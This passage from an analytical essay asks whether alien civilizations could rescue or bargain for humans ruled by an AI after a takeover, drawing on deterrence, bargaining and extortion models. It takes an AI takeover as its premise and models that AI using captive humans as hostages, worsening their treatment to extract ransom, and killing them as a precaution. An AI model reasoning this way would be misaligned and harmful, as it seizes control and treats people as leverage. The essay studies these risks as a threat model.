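Self-copying machines would also be unreliable rescuers. Crossing from Andromeda at a tenth of light speed would take them 25 million years, during which radiation would damage their memory. They could then make mistakes each time they reproduced. If 99.9 percent of copies are perfect, only about 37 percent of the machines will still match the original design after a thousand generations. Machines that lost their original purpose and only reproduced would tend to outnumber the rest. A patron whose machines stopped protecting humans in this way would have released another danger into the humans' galaxy.

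### How well the conclusion holds up

Millidge concludes that an attacker would need far more resources than a prepared defender, that the war could last millions or even billions of years, and that it would probably use up more than the winner gained. Correcting the size of the lasers strengthens this conclusion, because long-range attack turns out to be harder. The anonymous critic lists nine objections but thinks the conclusion is probably right.

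Some of these objections weaken Millidge's proposed defences. He suggests hiding equipment behind a black hole, but a black hole's gravity bends light inwards and can focus it on the area behind. Scattered habitats also give off as much heat in total as the same industry would in one place. This heat would help projectiles find them at close range, but it would not help anyone aim a laser using data five million years old.

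A more important limitation is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equally powerful and that there is no new physics. Faster-than-light travel could remove the delays that protect the defender, and a much stronger attacker might have the extra resources an attack requires. He also leaves out spying, alliances and most forms of sabotage. The defense has drawbacks even if nobody attacks, because scattered, moving habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star, and minds spread over great distances think more slowly.

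In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, the futurist reaches a similar conclusion about great distances but not short ones. He considers lasers, missiles and debris a terrible danger in Earth orbit, where everything is close together. Millidge agrees that attack and defence are more evenly matched between neighbouring stars. Force is therefore least likely to succeed over great distances, and outside powers would probably live that far away.

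### Retaliation and witnesses

Even an attack that succeeded could be dangerous for the attacker. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, used the logic of Cold War deterrence to ask whether a civilization would destroy another that might one day threaten it. He argues that the attacker would escape punishment only if it identified all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently removed the victim's ability to strike back, and had no other civilization willing and able to act against it. The chance of punishment is therefore

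P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no other civilization acts).

If each of the four probabilities is 95 percent, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 34 percent. An attacker could be very confident about every part of its plan and still face a risk that human governments would find alarming. Based on studies of how many cities a nuclear power would be willing to lose, Korhonen estimates that losing 1 to 10 percent of everything it has would be enough to deter a state.

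Survivors are a large part of the problem because their population could recover. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing at 1 percent a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short for a civilization that attacked to make itself safe forever.

The attacker would also have to worry about witnesses, possibly including civilizations it has never detected. Destroying a neighbour without provocation would show that it is dangerous, and others might strike it first to protect themselves. If ten unseen civilizations each had a 5 percent chance of acting, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. The chance of punishment in Korhonen's 95 percent case would then rise from 18.5 to almost 50 percent.

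Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, similarly argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest there are many more, and that something must be restraining them from attacking one another. But Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated civilizations whose attacks arrive instantly and completely destroy any weaker target, and found that selfish ones always ended up at war. Even civilizations that disliked killing sometimes struck first because they couldn't tell what a growing neighbour intended. The simulation leaves out long delays and surviving victims, which are the main reasons for restraint in Korhonen's account.

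*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows how much unseen parties can affect whether an attack is worthwhile. In one example, an agent finds a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. If nobody else is involved, the agent survives for an average of 2.63 of the next three periods if it strikes the neighbour and 1.91 if it does nothing. But unseen parties might punish the strike or help an agent that held back. Without knowing which, the agent can be confident that striking is better only if it puts the chance that any of them will act at 44.5 percent or less. Over two hundred further periods, that limit falls to 3.9 percent.

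Dam also points out that a witness might value the victim. If the witness is stronger than the attacker, it then has a reason to step in even though nobody has attacked it. This is the closest any of these models comes to an outside power defending subjugated humans, but Dam assumes that such witnesses could exist and doesn't estimate how common they would be.

### What witnesses would mean for a rescue

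Korhonen's witnesses act for their own safety, so their response to a ruling AI would depend on whether it seemed dangerous to them. A takeover on Earth might worry them because it shows what the AI does when it has the advantage. An attack on another civilization would worry them much more. They wouldn't need to care about the humans in either case, and they could stop fighting once the AI no longer threatened them.

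Intervention could also kill the humans. Korhonen expects interstellar retaliation to be indiscriminate, and a witness that wanted to cripple the AI quickly would probably aim at fixed targets, including Earth.

A patron that attacked to free the humans would also have to worry about how other civilizations saw the attack, because from millions of light-years away a rescue would look much like a conquest. The patron could broadcast its reasons, but a conqueror could also claim to be rescuing someone, and Korhonen assumes that civilizations at these distances can't easily verify one another's intentions. Fear of aggressors could therefore protect the ruling AI as well as its possible victims.

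The patron would also be unlikely to remove the AI's ability to strike back. If it had a 5 percent chance of doing this against an AI spread over a whole galaxy, and each of the other probabilities in Korhonen's formula were 95 percent, its chance of being punished would be about 96 percent. It might accept that risk, because a well-prepared patron could survive retaliation for the same reasons that the AI could survive the attack. A patron with strong moral reasons might also tolerate more risk than the civilizations in Korhonen's argument, which attack for their own safety. Retaliation is therefore a weaker obstacle to rescue than reaching the humans and getting them out alive.

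### Destroying Earth is easier than freeing anyone on it

A civilization in Andromeda could calculate where Earth will be when its lasers arrive. Astronomers find that an error of 15 metres in Earth's position today grows to only about 150 metres over ten million years. Earth can't move out of the way, and it is much larger than the spot Millidge has in mind. Wiblin takes Earth's survival as good evidence that no hostile galaxy-wide civilization is nearby.

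These weapons wouldn't help humans on the planet, because they would hit the captives along with the AI's guards. A laser beam would be hundreds of kilometres wide, and a projectile would land with the force of thousands of nuclear weapons. Humans in a moving habitat would be harder to kill by accident but also harder for a rescuer to find. The AI's most useful defence against attack would be to scatter everything it values and move it at random, which would also hide its captives.

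Destroying the AI's forces elsewhere might not let a patron collect the humans. An AI spread across a galaxy would have no single headquarters to destroy, and a small local system could keep guarding the humans after most of the AI's other systems were gone. The patron would have to land forces, defeat the guards and then hold the area. Korhonen notes that occupying a captured system for a long time makes an attack much more difficult and expensive.

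The AI could also see the rescuers braking thousands of years before they arrived, and it would need only moments to kill the people they had come for. The rescue would then have failed, even if the rescuers went on to conquer the territory.

People stored as brain scans would be easier to carry away, and a raider that reached an archive could transmit the contents home instead of shipping them. But the AI could keep copies in many places, and a raid, like a purchase, would help only the copies it took.

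An outside power that mainly wanted to prevent suffering might destroy Earth with everyone on it, rather than attempt a rescue, if it believed that the humans were suffering badly and that nobody could reach them. Sandberg imagines a civilization that attacks a neighbour because the neighbour uses its resources in ways that cause pain. Long-range weapons make destroying Earth much easier than freeing anyone.

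The distance to Earth would probably be far greater than in Millidge's example. If the AI's border were 100 million light-years from Earth, a patron there would be acting on information that was 200 million years out of date by the time its beam arrived. A ship traveling at 90 percent of light speed would spend 111 million years crossing the AI's territory to reach Earth, and the light from its launch would arrive 11 million years before the ship.

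### When force might work

A much older patron might be strong enough to ignore some of these limits. If neither side's technology can improve further, the patron's main advantage is its territory, which grows with the cube of the time it has spent expanding. For illustration, if attacking took a hundred times the resources of defending, the patron would need to have expanded for nearly five times as long as the AI. Even then, gathering those resources in one place would take a very long time.

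If technology has no such limits, an older civilization might have weapons that the AI couldn't resist or even recognize. Millidge's analysis doesn't cover this case, and Korhonen accepts that some civilizations might be practically invulnerable to retaliation. Such a civilization could defeat the AI, but it would still have to stop the AI from killing the humans first.

A ruling AI would be much easier to defeat soon after it took power. Millidge thinks a civilization still building up its first galaxy could be very vulnerable to a surprise attack, and an AI confined to one planet would be even more vulnerable. But at that stage it would be on the same planet as the humans, so bombardment would kill them too. A rescuer would need precise weapons and forces already close by.

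Those forces would have to be unusually close. Korhonen calculates that even if our galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilizations, they would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. An AI could use those centuries to build defences and spread to other stars. The most likely rescuer would be a civilization that had already stationed machines near Earth. Korhonen suggests that a very old civilization could have done this around most stars, but he is describing hostile civilizations that wanted to catch rivals early. Without such machines, another civilization would be very unlikely to meet the AI while it was young, because Hanson and colleagues expect humanity's descendants to wait a long time for contact.

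Force would also have a better chance if the AI kept some humans near its border. If the patron's nearest base were ten light-years away, its information about where the humans were would be only ten years old. A ship travelling at 90 percent of light speed would arrive about 13 months after the light from its launch, although braking would make the trip longer and easier to notice. At this range attack and defence are more evenly matched, and a quick raid might succeed where an invasion of the whole galaxy would fail.

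The AI would decide where the humans lived. If it feared a raid, it could move them millions of light-years from the border, or keep a few at the border and hold the rest as hostages. It would probably leave many of them within reach only if it had misjudged the outside power or wanted something in return for them. Wiblin argues that in war generally, an attacker with a specific goal could often achieve it with far fewer resources by negotiating.

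## What two expanding powers would bargain over at a border

When a ruling AI and an outside power met, they would have to settle who owned the galaxies between them. They might also want to trade knowledge or keep weapons away from the frontier. Attacking a well-prepared defender would probably use up more resources than it gained, so both would have a strong reason to agree. The humans would come up only if one side saw something to gain by mentioning them.

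### Why rivals usually prefer to settle

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so in principle they could always do better by agreeing in advance to the likely result. The political scientist James Fearon showed this with a simple model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked why states fight anyway.

Suppose an outside power and a ruling AI dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, the outside power wins all of it with probability p. The war costs the outside power a and the AI b, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth p − a to the outside power and 1 − p − b to the AI. Both prefer a settlement to war whenever the outside power's share, x, satisfies

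p − a < x < p + b.

The shares between these limits are the *bargaining range*. If each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.2 from fighting, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

In this example it makes no difference who attacks. Fearon shows that the range shrinks if striking first improves a side's chances. If whoever struck first won 75 percent of the time, attacking would be worth 0.55 to each side. They could not both get that much from a territory worth 1, so no peaceful division would last. If the border instead favoured defence, and an attacker won only 10 percent of the time, attacking would be worth −0.1, and neither side would attack however little it had. The border would probably stay wherever the two expansions met, and neither power could get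 much from the other by threatening war.

### How distance affects the chance of agreement

Fearon thinks rational states can go to war because each has private information about its strength or determination, and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

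In the border example, the two powers' estimates of their own chances would have to add up to more than 140 percent before the bargaining range disappeared. Distance makes errors that large easier to make. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees sailing boats at a modern seaside resort and concludes that the locals are no more advanced than he is. An outside power could make the same mistake about an AI whose industry lay 100 million light-years behind the border. But forces that far away could not reach the border before the light that revealed them, so old information about the interior is less dangerous than it might seem. Weapons hidden near the border would be a more serious problem.

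A settlement can also fail because one side would later have a reason to break it. Fearon's main example is a power that is growing stronger and cannot promise to keep its future demands modest. Suppose the territory yields 1 in each period, both sides value each period at 90 percent of the one before, and a war would cost each of them a fifth of the territory's total value. If the ruling AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 58 percent, fighting now is worth 3.00 to the outside power. Peace is worth only 2.98, even if the AI gives it everything in the first period, because the AI will take as much as it can from then on. The outside power would therefore attack even though neither side has misjudged the other.

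This problem is worst when power shifts quickly. The balance of power between two civilizations that had each expanded for 200 million years would shift slowly, leaving time to adjust the border in small steps. A sudden advance in weapons could still cause a war, if such advances remained possible.

AIs may be better than states at binding themselves, for example by handing a negotiation to a system that can only follow fixed instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, points out that this could make matters worse. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource before either could verify what the other had done. In the border example, either demand would have been acceptable by itself, but they can't both be met. If the negotiators were ten light-years apart, news of one side's commitment would take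 at least ten years to reach the other, which could make its own conflicting commitment in the meantime.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AIs that developed separately might find each other just as hard to understand, although they would have better tools for doing so.

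Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that some things cannot be divided, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia quarrelled over in 1870. He finds this less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other with money or land, take turns, or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, since a lottery would settle any dispute if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Distance has little effect on this problem. Galaxies are easy to divide, and if the humans existed as brain scans, both powers could have copies.

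### Adding the humans to the bargain

To add the humans to the same example, suppose the outside power values their good treatment as much as one millionth of the disputed territory, and the ruling AI would treat them well in exchange for one billionth. These numbers are invented. If the territory contained a million galaxies, the outside power would give up at most one galaxy for the humans, and the AI would accept a thousandth of a galaxy, or about 100 million stars. Any amount in between would leave both better off, and they could transfer it by moving the border very slightly.

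Threatening war would be much less useful. The outside power would lose 0.2 in a war, which is 200,000 times what it would gain if the humans were treated well. The AI could do the same calculation, so it would ignore a threat to fight over the humans alone. Including them in a larger dispute would hardly help, because the smallest share of territory the outside power would accept instead of war would change by less than a millionth.

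On these numbers, a patron would trade for better treatment of the humans rather than threaten force. This result depends on the losses from a war exceeding the value the patron places on the humans, and several things could close that gap.

The patron might care far more about the humans. With an even chance of winning, it would fight for them if it valued their good treatment at more than two-fifths of the whole territory. A civilization with an absolute rule against slavery might feel that strongly, but one that weighed the humans against everything else it could do with 400,000 galaxies probably would not. Or the patron might be so much stronger that defeating the AI would use up resources worth less than a millionth of the territory. It could then demand almost anything, and good treatment for the humans would be among the easiest demands for the AI to meet.

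A patron might also threaten something smaller than war. Suppose the two powers had a trade worth a ten-millionth of the territory to each of them. If the patron cancelled it, the patron would lose only a tenth of what the humans' good treatment is worth to it. The AI would lose a hundred times what it would give up by treating them well, so the threat is believable. The patron could even run a small risk of war. With a one-in-a-million chance of war, each side would lose 0.0000002 of the territory on average, which is less than the humans' good treatment is worth to the patron but 200 times what the AI would save by refusing. Fearon notes that states sometimes run real risks of war to show that they are serious. But nobody knows how to create a one-in-a-million chance of war without creating a much larger one by accident.

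Binding commitments could have a bigger effect. If the patron had visibly programmed its forces to attack unless the humans were treated well, the AI would give way, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. But the AI could have bound itself earlier to ignore all such threats, and then both would face a war that neither wanted.

Reputation is a weaker reason to fight. Fearon mentions that some historians explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to convince other states of America's resolve. A patron might likewise fight once so that other ruling AIs would take it seriously. But it would need an enormous number of similar cases to justify a war in which it lost 200,000 times what it gained, and a power with about 15 neighbours would not have that many.

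### Why an ally is easier to protect than a captive

*Extended deterrence* is a threat to fight on behalf of somebody else, as when the United States promised to defend Western Europe. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, explain why such threats are less convincing than a threat to defend oneself. Almost everyone believes that a state will resist an attack on its own territory, but during the Cold War some people doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris. Defense Priorities (2025), a foreign policy think tank, adds that the promise is less credible when the third party's fate isn't vital to the defender.

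An ally can discourage its defender from abandoning it by threatening to leave. In Zagare and Kilgour's model, a challenger makes a demand, the ally decides whether to hold firm, and the defender decides whether to support the ally. If the defender abandons it, the ally can break off the relationship and turn to somebody else. The defender doesn't care much about the issue in dispute, but would rather fight than lose the ally. They find that an unconditional promise of support works only if the ally's threat to leave is highly credible. German leaders backed Austria in the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 partly because they feared that Austria would otherwise move closer to Britain and France. Subjugated humans could not make this threat, because they would have no support to withdraw from their patron or offer to anyone else.

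An ally's behaviour also makes the defender's words more believable. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager, 2015) shows that even a statement that requires no sacrifice can be informative if it emboldens the ally. An emboldened ally takes more risks, which makes the defender more likely to have to fight, so a bluffing defender would be reluctant to encourage the ally. Humans with no power might not hear the statement, and they could not take any risks that mattered to the defender if they did.

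Historical evidence suggests similar obstacles, though researchers disagree about much of it. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett 1984) examined 54 attempts to protect another state between 1900 and 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting, and when the defending side had stronger forces on the spot. Nuclear weapons, formal alliances and the defender's firmness in earlier crises made no consistent difference. When deterrence failed, defenders were more likely to fight for states that were allies or had military value. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar 2006) found that nuclear weapons and alliances did matter, as did trade, arms transfers and the balance of forces. Humans deep inside the AI's territory would be poorly placed by either study's findings,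 because they would have no trade with the patron and no military value to it, and all the forces around them would belong to the AI.

The patron would also find it harder to help captives than to protect an ally. Protecting an ally means telling a rival not to cross a border, and everyone can see whether the rival has obeyed. For captives, the patron has to make the AI change what it is already doing, or prevent a decline so gradual that no single step seems worth a crisis. A power can raise a third party's interests in peace talks, as Britain did for its Native American allies at Ghent in 1814, without being willing to keep fighting for them.

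Minorities with foreign supporters are a closer comparison than allies. *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2003) assumes that a government anticipates outside intervention and adjusts its treatment of a minority accordingly. It concludes that access to outside help should affect how well the government treats the minority, but not how often the minority rebels. If so, humans might benefit from a patron that never had to act. Han and Mylonas, who study why states treat ethnic groups differently, find that foreign support can help or harm a minority. Governments tend to accommodate minorities backed by an ally and repress those backed by an enemy. If the same is true at a border between civilizations, the humans would be safest with a patron on good terms with the ruling AI, and a hostile patron might harm them just by showing an interest.

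Outside support can also encourage people to take risks that get them killed. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman uses wars in the Balkans to argue that the hope of foreign protection has encouraged some groups to rebel, and that governments have then retaliated against civilians. Subjugated humans would have little ability to rebel, so this danger seems smaller for them. An AI that worried about it could keep the patron's existence secret.

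### Promises about the interior

Suppose the patron gives the AI something in exchange for a promise to treat the humans well. A promise about the border would be fairly easy to enforce. If the AI moved weapons into a zone it had agreed to leave empty, nearby observers would see them within years, and the patron could move its own weapons in. The patron would also have a strong reason to respond, because the AI's weapons would threaten it directly.

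A promise about people 100 million light-years away has none of these advantages. Human rights treaties have a similar weakness, which the legal scholar Oona Hathaway explains in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) by comparing them with trade agreements. A country that raises tariffs hurts its trading partners, and they can raise theirs in return, but torturing its own citizens does no direct harm to other states, and they would gain nothing by torturing theirs. Likewise, a patron that had humans of its own could not punish the ruling AI by mistreating them.

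Hathaway compared treaty membership with 166 countries' records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation over nearly 40 years. Countries often broke the treaties they had joined. After allowing for other influences, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better behaviour across all its members, and several that seemed to be associated with worse. Fully democratic countries, however, tended to behave better after joining. This doesn't prove that treaties cause abuse, since countries with bad records may be keener to sign, but she suggests that signing can relieve pressure on a government to change. A ruling AI might similarly make a generous promise to improve relations with its neighbour and then do nothing.

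Paying in instalments would help deter cheating. Suppose the patron pays the AI ten times the cost of good treatment every year, and news of a breach takes 100 million years to reach the border. If the AI cheated, it would collect 100 million years of payments and spend nothing on the humans. Keeping its promise would earn it slightly less each year, but indefinitely, so it would come out ahead after about 111 million years. If the patron paid only twice the cost, this would take 200 million years, so a more generous payment is also safer. The arrangement works only if the AI is very patient. Even at ten times the cost, an AI that discounted the future by more than about one part in 43 million a year would do better to cheat. The arrangement would also fail if the AI could fake evidence of good treatment.

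The patron could avoid most of these problems by offering the AI something in exchange for letting the humans leave. It would hand over its side of the trade only after checking who had arrived, and could then look after them itself. Living people would need more than 100 million years to travel from Earth to such a border, so the AI would have to send scans or raise a population near it. The patron still could not be sure that the AI had kept no copies.

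### How a patron's concern could make things worse

The patron's concern can help the humans, but it could also give the ruling AI a reason to threaten them, since the patron has something to offer in exchange for their safety. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt sees little reason for anyone to want to harm a powerless group of humans for its own sake, but he mentions threats as one possible motive and thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

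*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three conditions under which extortion works well. The threatener must have much more to gain than to lose, the demand must be small compared with the harm threatened, and carrying out the threat must hurt the victim far more than the threatener. An AI that held humans could meet all three. Suppose it demands a ten-millionth of the disputed territory from a patron that values the humans as much as a millionth of that territory, and that the AI would lose the equivalent of a billionth by hurting them. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the patron will give in, it expects to gain ten billionths from the threat and lose about one. It should make the threat unless it thinks the chance is below about 1 percent.

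In that example the patron refuses nine times out of ten. If the AI then carries out its threat, the humans suffer only because the patron cared about them, since the AI would have had no reason to hurt them if its neighbour had been indifferent.

The AI might not carry out the threat, since by then it would gain nothing from doing so. The patron's threat of war had the same weakness, but the patron would lose a fifth of the territory by going to war, while the AI would lose only a billionth of it by being cruel. A slight benefit to the AI's reputation, or a simple automatic commitment, would be enough to make the cruelty worthwhile. Threats to harm the humans would therefore be much more believable than threats to go to war for them.

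### Telling a purchase from a ransom

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also notes that extortion has the same payoffs as bargaining over gains from trade. In both cases the patron pays, the humans fare better than they would without the payment, and both powers prefer the deal to no deal. Whether the payment is a purchase or a ransom depends on what the AI would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

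A patron that pays the AI to preserve the humans' shelter makes the humans better off if the AI would otherwise have cleared the shelter away to use the material. In that case, the AI gives up a real benefit in exchange for the payment. If the AI would have left the shelter alone and threatens to destroy it only because the patron might pay, the payment is a ransom, and at best it leaves the humans as well off as they would have been without the patron.

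The patron can't observe what the AI would have done, and the AI has a reason to lie about it. An AI that was mildly fond of its humans could claim that it had been about to kill them. If it expected to meet patrons who would trade for better treatment of the humans, it might also keep them in poor conditions long before contact so that it had more improvement to offer. This incentive works against the hope that an AI would treat humans well because it expected to be judged.

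A patron could reduce the problem by basing its offer on how the AI had treated its humans since the takeover. It might offer the most to an AI that had treated them well, and nothing to one that had made their lives worse so that it could demand something for relieving them. This would reward good treatment before contact, but it would also mean abandoning the humans who were suffering most, and a patron that cared about them might find that very hard once it had met them.

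### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is a policy of never giving in to threats. If the AI is sure that the patron will refuse, it gains nothing by threatening. The patron could still make ordinary purchases under this policy, provided it could tell an offer to sell from a threat.

The policy has to be very convincing. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of payment was enough to make a threat worthwhile, and a patron that cares about humans will always seem as though it might give in. The AI could also try several neighbours. If 15 of them each had a 1 percent chance of paying, the chance that at least one paid would be 14 percent. The policy also would not deter an AI that had committed itself before contact to threatening anyone who cared about the humans. It would carry out its threats whatever it learned about the patron, so the humans would suffer if the patron refused to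 pay.

A patron could instead hide its concern by posing as a collector with a passing interest in extinct species, or by buying through a neighbour that didn't care. This would keep the price down and make threatening the humans look pointless. It would work best for a single purchase of scans, because a buyer who kept asking how the humans were living would soon reveal its concern.

### Giving threats a harmless target

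Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent add a meaningless goal to the things it values, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal. A patron might, for example, come to hate the existence of metal spheres of one exact size. The AI could then threaten to make those spheres instead of harming the humans. The patron would concede as much as it would have for the humans, but if bargaining failed, the AI would make the spheres and no one would suffer.

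The Center on Long-Term Risk treats surrogate goals as one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For this to work, the patron would have to care slightly more about the spheres than about the humans, and the AI would have to believe it. The AI would also want to know that the patron would not negotiate harder now that nothing real was at stake. The patron would therefore make concessions as often as before, and the only change would be that the humans were safer.

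The AI might still prefer to threaten the humans rather than the spheres. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a threatener may know something that makes the original target more attractive. A ruling AI already has the humans in its power and might save resources by neglecting them, but it would have to build the spheres. The patron could make the spheres a better target, for example by caring about them much more, but it would then be easier to exploit and would have to concede more each time.

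Timing is another difficulty. The Center suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A patron would therefore need to prepare before contact, perhaps before it knew that humans existed. An outside power might be unable to adopt such goals at all if its makers had forbidden their AI to change its own values. In a similar example from the Center, human developers impose such a ban for safety and then die in a war, leaving nobody who can approve an exception.

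It also proposes *simulated conflict*, in which two powers agree to simulate a war if negotiations fail and to accept the result. This could save humans from being killed in a real war between their ruler and a patron. Both powers would have to reveal enough about their weapons to make the simulation accurate, and on Fearon's account they have reasons not to. They might also disagree about which version of the procedure to use.

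A patron might do better to deter extortion by announcing that it would end all trade with any AI that threatened the humans it ruled for gain. If that trade were worth more to the AI than the ransom it could expect, the threat would no longer be worthwhile. Other neighbours might join the boycott even if they did not care about humans, because an AI that found extortion profitable could later threaten something they valued.

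## Whether humans would have any standing at the border

When a patron uses payments, threats or promises on the humans' behalf, the humans are still only the subject of the negotiations. A weak people can sometimes become a party to the talks if it holds land that both powers need, knows something they don't, works or fights for one of them, or is free to change sides. If it has none of these advantages, it needs a right that the powers already accept.

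### What humans could offer or withhold

Land is the least promising of these. Earth would lie deep inside the AI's territory, perhaps 100 million light-years from the border, and neither power would need it for defence or supplies. If the AI had settled some humans near the border, it could take back the land they lived on.

Humans might have more to offer as witnesses. An outside power would want to know what the AI's makers had trained it to do, what it had promised them and how it had behaved before it was strong enough to take over. Distant descendants would know only what the AI had let them learn, but the people who built it might survive as brain scans.

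However, knowledge gives people standing only if they can refuse to share it. Whoever held a scan of a person could search it for memories, or run copies of the person until one of them talked. The AI could also delete anything embarrassing before letting outsiders examine the scan. Humans' knowledge might therefore raise the price of their scans without giving them any say in the sale.

### A model in which humans can leave

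Useful workers have more to bargain with, especially if they can go elsewhere. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for any government to punish. The AI wants zinc, which humans produce. Equally strong AIs control the areas nearby, and humans can move part of their production to one of those areas.

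In each period the AI can trade with the humans, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that they would rather stay. Stealing brings it S at once, but the humans then leave for good, and it gets only s in each later period. Skimming brings it T every period. Trading brings it the least, so it never trades. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. If the AI values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, skimming is worth T/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). It therefore skims if

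δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is what the AI would lose later by driving people away, and the right side is what it would gain now by taking everything. Suppose stealing brings 10 in the first period and 2 in each later period, while skimming brings 6 in every period. The AI will skim if it values the next period at least half as much as this one.

The rival AI only has to take less from the newcomers than their own AI would by stealing, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. In Thompson's model, the rival robs them too, and they end up worse off than if their own AI had only skimmed.

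Thompson also considers humans who can't leave, whether for lack of an exit or because the AIs collude or one AI dominates the rest. He argues that even then a patient AI would tax them rather than take everything, since people who lose everything produce less. It might own them as slaves, but it would feed, treat and educate them if that raised their output. An AI with only one chance to take anything might have to pay in advance, because the humans could refuse to produce more than they needed. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor leave. He expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient.

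All these results depend on the AI wanting what humans produce. Thompson argues that it would, because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than humans, it might have better uses for its computing power and leave the zinc to them. That explains why an AI would trade with people who already support themselves on their own land, but not why an AI that controlled all the land would let them have any. If the energy and material that kept one person alive could run a machine that produced more, the AI would gain by replacing the person. A ruling AI with millions of years of engineering behind it would almost certainly have such machines, so it would lose nothing if the humans stopped working or left.

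Leaving would also be hardest for the people who most needed to. Even at 90 percent of light speed, the journey from Earth to such a distant border would take about 48 million years by the travellers' clocks, and the AI would control every shipyard and transmitter on the way. A few people living near the border might leave, but their leaving would not protect the rest. In the example above, if it reduced the AI's later takings only from 10 to 9, the AI would still do better to steal from everyone.

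A patron's interest in humans could even make escape harder. An AI that hoped to sell humans to its neighbour would want to stop them from escaping there, because the neighbour could then get them without buying them. Two powers that wanted a quiet border might also agree to return runaways, which is a form of the collusion that prevents exit in Thompson's model.

### Allies or potential traitors

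Humans might be more useful to a ruling AI in a war. The AI could not rule out hostile aliens and would want every advantage against them. Evolution depends on accidents, and even the genetic code might have taken another form, so minds that evolved on Earth might think of strategies that an enemy would not predict. Humans with redesigned brains could contribute more than people can today. Humans might also be valuable as trusted partners. If they and the AI had lived together for a very long time without betraying each other, neither could quickly build the same trust with a newcomer, and whoever destroyed that trust could not get it back.

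This argument is stronger for an AI that shares power with humans than for one that rules them. A ruling AI could get unpredictability from random numbers or from strange minds evolved in simulations, without relying on captives. Trust is valuable between parties that can hurt each other, but subjugated humans couldn't hurt the AI. The AI would also have already betrayed its partners by taking over.

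Humans who could help the ruling AI against an alien power could also help the alien power, and people ruled against their will would have a reason to. An AI that planned far ahead might kill them early, before they became harder to control. If a betrayal would do three times as much damage as loyal service would do good, the AI should give humans a military role only when it thought the chance of betrayal was below 25 percent. It could avoid that risk by keeping humans harmless, which would make it less likely to kill them as a precaution but leave it no reason to consult them.

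The United States took precautions of this kind against the Creeks, a Native people of the south-east, after a war with a Creek faction called the Red Sticks. In August 1814 General Andrew Jackson imposed the Treaty of Fort Jackson, under which the Creeks gave up 23 million acres, including more than half of present-day Alabama, according to the Library of Congress' *Andrew Jackson*. The Creeks also had to end all communication with Britain and Spanish Florida. Jackson even took land along the Florida border from towns that had stayed friendly to the United States, because he wanted a buffer between the Creeks and the Spanish, according to the National Park Service's *Treaty of Fort Jackson*. In 1962 the Indian Claims Commission authorized nearly four million dollars in compensation for nearly nine million acres, or about 45 cents an acre.

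A ruling AI that worried about desertion would probably start by removing all humans from its border, even the loyal ones, because that is where they could harm it most and would have the most bargaining power.

### Native peoples between empires

Jackson had reason to cut the Creeks off from other powers, because Native peoples had long drawn strength from the rivalry between empires. *From Borderlands to Borders* (1999), by the historians Adelman and Aron, uses "borderlands" to mean zones that rival colonial powers contested. Around the Great Lakes, in the lower Missouri Valley and along the Rio Grande, competition among Britain, France and Spain allowed Native peoples to divert colonizers from their original plans and to trade and negotiate on terms at least partly their own. Nation-states later replaced the empires and turned these zones into fixed borders, which left newcomers with less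 need to share the land.

Such leverage could disappear quickly, as it did south of the Great Lakes in the 1790s. In 1791 a Native alliance using British weapons and supplies destroyed about a quarter of the United States Army in a single battle. British officials in Canada hoped to turn the alliance into a separate Native state. By 1794, however, Britain was at war with France in Europe and wanted American goodwill, so it shelved the plan and agreed to give up its forts on American soil. The alliance lost much of its support as a result.

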